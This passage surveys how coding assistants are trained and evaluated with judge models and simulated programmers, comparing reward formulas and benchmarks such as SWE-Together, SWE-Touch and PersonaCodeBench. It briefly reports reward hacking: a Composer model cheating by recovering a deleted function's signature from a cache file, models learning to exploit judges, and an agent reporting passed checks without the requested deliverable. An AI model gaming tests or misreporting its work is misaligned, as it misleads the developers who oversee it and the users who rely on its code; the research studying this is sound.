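Training on live reactions requires a product with a very large number of users, and each update has to wait for them to respond. Developers can avoid both problems by replacing these users with a language model. The model can act as a judge that scores finished code against a written list of criteria. It can also play a programmer who replies, objects and asks for changes while the assistant works.

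### Tests as a gate

Suppose a judge gives each patch a quality score $s$ between 0 and 1, and let $T$ be 1 if the patch passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum adds the two. A gate counts quality only if the patch passes:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = wT + (1-w)s, \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = T\,\big[w + (1-w)s\big].$$

The two rewards differ only for failing patches. Suppose a third assistant attempts the earlier task of deciding whether two email addresses belong to the same customer. It writes a well-named, well-documented function that only checks whether the addresses are identical, which fails the hidden test because of the capital letter and the trailing space. The quality scores below are invented, and $w$ is 0.4.

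| Version of `same_customer` | Tests | Quality $s$ | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the existing helper | Pass | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Repeats the helper's code | Pass | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Well documented but wrong | Fail | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0 |

Under the weighted sum, the wrong function scores higher than the working one that repeats code. Setting $w$ above 0.5 would prevent this, because the worst passing patch would then score higher than the best failing one.

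Even then, a weighted sum can favour the wrong habits over many attempts. Suppose $w = 0.6$, a careful approach passes 60% of the time with a quality of 0.4, and a polished approach passes 40% of the time with a quality of 0.9. The weighted sum averages 0.52 for the careful approach and 0.60 for the polished one, so training would favour the approach that fails more often. The gate averages 0.46 for the careful approach and 0.38 for the polished one, so training would favour the careful approach. A polished approach that passed 50% of the time would still win under the gate, with an average of 0.48, but many developers would accept that lower pass rate in exchange for the higher quality.

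The gate also has drawbacks. If every attempt at a task fails, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. A good patch that fails an unfair test also gets no credit for its quality. The gate's main advantage is on tasks where every attempt passes, because the judge can separate attempts that the tests score equally.

### What Cursor rewards besides correct code

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward based on the code's correctness, its succinctness and how well it follows software engineering principles. Cursor also rewards coding style and communication separately, and penalizes habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The report doesn't give a formula for combining these with correctness, so outsiders can't tell whether a failing patch still earns credit for style.

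The report does describe one safeguard against style counting for too much. Cursor's training compares several attempts at the same task. A common procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts fail and two pass, with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, they score −1, −1, +1 and +1. If all four pass and differ only slightly in style, with rewards of 1.00, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.02, they get the same scores. Cursor leaves out the division because it makes a trivial difference in style affect the model as strongly as the difference between working and broken code.

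Effort has its own penalty, which grows more slowly as the work gets longer:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}.$$

In this formula, $x$ combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns the model uses, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With invented values of $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, raising $x$ from 0 to 3 adds 2 points to the penalty, while raising it from 96 to 99 adds only 0.3. The penalty therefore strongly encourages the model to finish easy requests quickly but lets it keep working on hard ones. It accounts for the time a user waits, but not for the time a reviewer spends reading the patch.

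Training also had side effects. The model sometimes began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use the terminal for everything, and Cursor added rewards when it saw such behaviour.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains how the written hints mentioned earlier can teach style to the next version of the model. A session can include hundreds of tool calls, so one confusing explanation or style violation barely affects the final reward. Cursor finds the message where the model could have done better and inserts a short hint just before it. The hint changes the probabilities of what the model would write next. Cursor then trains the model to move towards those probabilities without the hint, for that message only.

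If the model had written a second copy of the email-tidying code, for instance, the hint might be "Look for an existing helper before writing a new one". The method depends on the hint improving the model's behavior, so it can correct a bad habit more easily than a lack of ability.

Tests still supply the reward on many of Composer 2.5's training tasks, so extra rewards for style don't remove the incentive to exploit the tests. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a codebase and the model has to rebuild it. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

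Cursor's published results for Composer 2 cover accuracy, speed and cost. A separate evaluation uses a rubric to grade the quality of code and comments, but the report doesn't compare models trained with and without the style rewards. Cursor says that communication and well-judged effort matter to users, which is plausible, but the reports don't include human reviewers' judgments of whether the extra rewards made the code easier to accept.

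### Would reviewers agree with the judge?

A judge model applies only the criteria it is given. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, lists seven for coding tasks. It gives a weight of 0.15 to the patch itself: whether it is minimal, fixes the root cause and stays within files the agent has read. The other 0.85 is for how well the agent checked its work, such as whether its tests would fail on a wrong patch. This directly rewards good accompanying tests, which hidden-test scores usually ignore. But no criterion covers naming, documentation or the use of existing helpers.

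The judge's scores rose during *Orchard*'s training. The patches could have improved, or the model could have just learned to produce features the judge scores highly.

A judge model and a person can give the same work different scores even when both use a good list of criteria. *Trace2Eval* (2026) evaluates coding agents on tasks from real use. Two people scored the same work independently, and the researchers revised the scoring guide until the two agreed closely. A third person then reviewed their scores and reasons and set the final scores. When the researchers gave the same guide to a judge model, its scores did not match the human scores well enough, so they had to write separate, more detailed instructions for it.

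A developer would need to repeat this comparison after training, because the model may have learned to exploit the judge. To test the quality score directly, the developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with hidden tests alone and one with a quality score added, and ask maintainers to review passing patches from both without knowing which copy wrote each patch. If the quality score worked, P(rejected | passes) would be lower for the second copy. No such experiment from 2025 or 2026 is easy to find, although one may exist. A higher quality score alone does not show that reviewers would also prefer the new code.

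### Corrections rebuilt from real sessions

A judge that reads only the final patch can't tell how much help the assistant needed. ColBench's simulated programmer answers questions but never objects to the work. To simulate a programmer who does object, Meta researchers built *SWE-Together*, starting from 11,260 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, about half of them from SWE-chat. They kept the sessions where they could restore the code, identify what the user wanted and check the result, which left 109 tasks, about 1% of the total.

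For each task, a language model plays the original user, using an analysis of what that person wanted and when they stepped in. After each of the agent's turns, the model gets a summary of the work so far and either stays silent, which is the default, or sends one message. The message can ask a question, add a requirement, redirect the agent or ask the agent to check something outside the code. Replaying the original messages word for word wouldn't work, because a different agent makes different mistakes at different times.

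Another model writes a weighted list of goals for each task before any agent attempts it. A judge then examines the final code and test results to decide which goals the agent met. An attempt passes if it earns at least 85% of the total weight. The goals cover what the code should do and sometimes how the agent should work, such as finding the cause of a bug before editing, but they don't measure readability.

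The researchers separately count the corrections the agent needed:

$$\text{User Correction} = N_{\text{corrections}} + 0.2\, N_{\text{nudges}}.$$

A correction says outright that something is wrong, while a nudge only expresses doubt. New requirements and ordinary questions don't count.

| Model | Pass rate | User Correction per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
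| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

The best model and the two weakest rank the same by pass rate and by corrections. In the middle, the two GLM models move ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on corrections, but the differences are at most 0.06 per task, with two attempts at each task. The correlation between pass rate and corrections is −0.92. The researchers conclude that stronger models need less steering. This is probably true, but the simulated programmer steps in when work goes wrong, so the two measures were bound to be related. Corrections are most useful for comparing models with equal pass rates, but the only two such models here also needed the same amount of correction.

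To check the simulation, four people read pairs of sessions and guessed which one involved the real user. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time (95% interval 40.5% to 51.6%), so they could hardly tell the difference. However, the simulator relied on what the real user had said. Unlike real programmers, it also can't interrupt the agent, look at the screen or edit a file.

### When the simulated programmer edits the code

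*Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that users had changed the code themselves in 59% of SWE-chat sessions. Its framework, SWE-Touch, tests how an agent handles such changes in the middle of a task.

The researchers work out which parts of the code matter by looking at where three models read and edited. A separate agent then writes a plausible edit there, seven lines long on average, that conflicts with the task. Three test runs check each edit. The tests must fail with the edit alone, pass with the human fix alone, and fail with both together, so an agent can't succeed by adding a correct fix and leaving the conflicting edit in place. When the agent reaches that part of the code, the edit appears with a message from the simulated user. This can happen up to three times.

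The main experiment used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three runs per model. The figures are pass rates based only on the hidden tests.

| Model | Working alone | With conflicting edits | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 2 → 2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 3 → 8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | 4 → 5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | 5 → 3 |
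| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 6 → 7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 7 → 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | 8 → 6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | 9 → 9 |

The average loss was 7.7 points. The changes in rank look large partly because the models ranked third to seventh started within four points of each other, so the size of each model's loss is more informative. MiniMax M2.7 lost 13.8 points and GLM 5.1 lost 4.3, and nothing in their scores when working alone suggested this difference. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the agent had kept the user's conflicting code.

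SWE-Touch is a stress test, because every user edit in it is wrong by design, whereas real users' edits are often corrections. An agent that keeps a user's code out of deference fails, though a programmer might want it to do that, or might prefer that it point out the conflict and ask. The hidden tests don't measure whether the agent asks a good question or gives a clear warning. So although SWE-Touch makes the situation more like real work, its score includes none of the missing criteria.

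### Requirements that depend on the user

*PersonaCodeBench* does change what counts as success. Wang and colleagues took existing coding tasks and gave each one a user with particular needs, such as a shop owner who can't install software or a first-time contributor who needs a patch ready for review. The version used for comparing models has 100 tasks with 186 added requirements. The researchers define each requirement, and what would satisfy it, before the agent starts.

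A control program determines when the simulated programmer may reveal each requirement. If the agent's response falls short, the simulated programmer says what is missing and the agent tries again. To pass, the agent must write correct code and meet every added requirement, so good code can't make up for a poor explanation, or the reverse.

Any code reviewer would recognize some of the failures. For one shop owner, the agent wrote a patch and a script to undo it, tested the script, and left the program in its original state. For a manager, it reported that its checks had passed but didn't deliver the list of user actions and visible results the manager had asked for.

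The researchers tested the effect of the personal requirements on one model, GPT-6 Luna.

| Version of the benchmark | Original task solved | Added requirements met | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements revealed gradually | 24% | 50% | 19% |
| All requirements given at the start | 26% | 51% | 20% |
| No personal requirements | 45% | – | 45% |

The model solved 45% of the original tasks without the added demands but only 24% with them, even before counting whether it satisfied the user. Telling it all the demands at the start hardly helped, so it seems to have trouble meeting them rather than discovering them.

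The size of the drop is unreliable, though. The researchers looked for tasks that GPT-6 Luna solved without the added requirements but failed with them, which builds part of the drop into the benchmark. GPT-6 Luna is also both the simulated programmer and the judge. The researchers don't rank the other models by the original tests alone, so it's unclear whether personal requirements change the ranking.

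### How simulated programmers differ from real ones

The most direct comparison for programming comes from *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026), which presents a method for helping users check generated code. The researchers ran most of their evaluation with simulated users and repeated a subset with real ones. The real users' final pass rate fell between those of two simulators, one based on a DeepSeek model and one on a GPT model, so simulators may be useful for estimating an average pass rate. But the simulators had a full description of what the user wanted, and similar pass rates don't show that simulated and real users would accept the same code or object to the same faults.

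Their manner differs a great deal. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with real users in 5,000 coding conversations. A language model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests and responded to the assistant. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 groups and compared the share of real users in each group, $P$, with the share of simulated ones, $Q$:

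$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of shares is from another, and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is zero if the two sets are identical. Two samples of real users differed by 0.028. The closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246, and the furthest by 0.608. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some useful behaviour, such as rejecting a proposed solution and asking for another. It did not reproduce users who were terse and gave orders, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users rarely showed.

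In Mehri and colleagues' study, a simple classifier could tell real users from simulated ones at least 91% of the time, while *SWE-Together*'s human readers could barely do so. The results are compatible because *SWE-Together* gives its simulator a detailed record of one person's session, whereas Mehri and colleagues gave theirs only a goal. They also took their real conversations from a general chatbot, not from agents working in a codebase.

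Simulated users are also more cooperative than real users and less likely to leave, according to evidence cited in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026). Suppose an assistant has a 50% chance of solving a task without asking anything, and each of up to five questions adds 8 percentage points. With a simulated programmer who answers everything, asking all five raises its success rate to 90%. If a real programmer has a 15% chance of giving up at each question, she stays through all five only 44% of the time, and the success rate falls to 40%. Training with the simulator would still teach the assistant to ask all five.

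Simulated users differ from real ones in what they object to, as well as how often. The same study took real chatbot conversations and compared the user's actual next message with a simulated one. Real users pushed back more when the assistant challenged something they had said they believed. The main simulator, a GPT model, changed its behaviour far less in these cases and tended to repeat its request. Its objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was factually wrong, and it sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users.

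If this carries over to programming, a simulated programmer may notice a bug that a busy person would miss, but may also give in on a design choice that a real maintainer would defend. The researchers improved the simulator by limiting what it was supposed to know, but showing it examples of real users didn't help.

Differences between simulated and real users can distort agents' scores. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 simulators carried out the same tasks, none of which involved programming. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators, which also gave more positive feedback than the people did. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) makes a similar criticism of simulated developers and proposes using records from GitHub and coding sessions to vary how clear, consistent and expert these simulated developers are.

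The right mixture of requests depends on the product. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) analysed 4,782 sessions in JetBrains code editors. Bug fixes and new features made up 45% of the users' messages, compared with 94% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The users' other messages included questions, planning and code review. Three public collections of coding sessions, including SWE-chat, each had a different pattern, so a simulated programmer modelled on one product's users may be a poor match for another's.

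### Trying the trained assistant on people

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tests whether the choice of simulator matters to the people who use the trained assistant. The study trained copies of a small model in the same way except for the simulator. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another started from the same model but was trained on messages from real users. 283 people compared the resulting assistants side by side over at least five turns.

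| Comparison | Share of choices won (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% (46.5% to 54.9%) |
| Trained with the simulator that learned from real messages, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% (54.3% to 61.8%) |
| Trained with the simulator that learned from real messages, against the one trained with role-playing | 57.3% (53.4% to 61.1%) |

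Training had raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with the role-playing simulator, but people noticed no overall improvement. A larger role-playing model didn't help either, but a larger simulator trained on real messages did, at least on a benchmark of recorded requests.

The participants wrote blog posts, stories and personal statements. The researchers chose writing partly because most people can do it, unlike programming in Python. On the benchmark, the assistants trained with the two simulators did not differ significantly on coding questions, perhaps because those answers depend more on solving the problem than on handling the conversation. The study is good evidence that a role-playing simulator can mislead developers, but weaker evidence that training an assistant with a more realistic one would lead to code that programmers prefer.

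*CollabLLM*'s trial with 201 people also used writing tasks. None of these studies measured how much code programmers accepted from an assistant trained with simulated programmers, or how long they took to review it.

Before such a trial with users, developers can run a much cheaper check by pairing the assistant with a simulator it wasn't trained with. With the role-playing simulator, the two assistants from the writing study scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7. With the simulator that learned from real messages, the role-play-trained assistant scored 72.9 and the other 82.5. With a third simulator, which neither had trained with, the scores were 73.0 and 82.8. A large drop with an unfamiliar simulator suggests that the assistant has adapted to one simulator's behavior.
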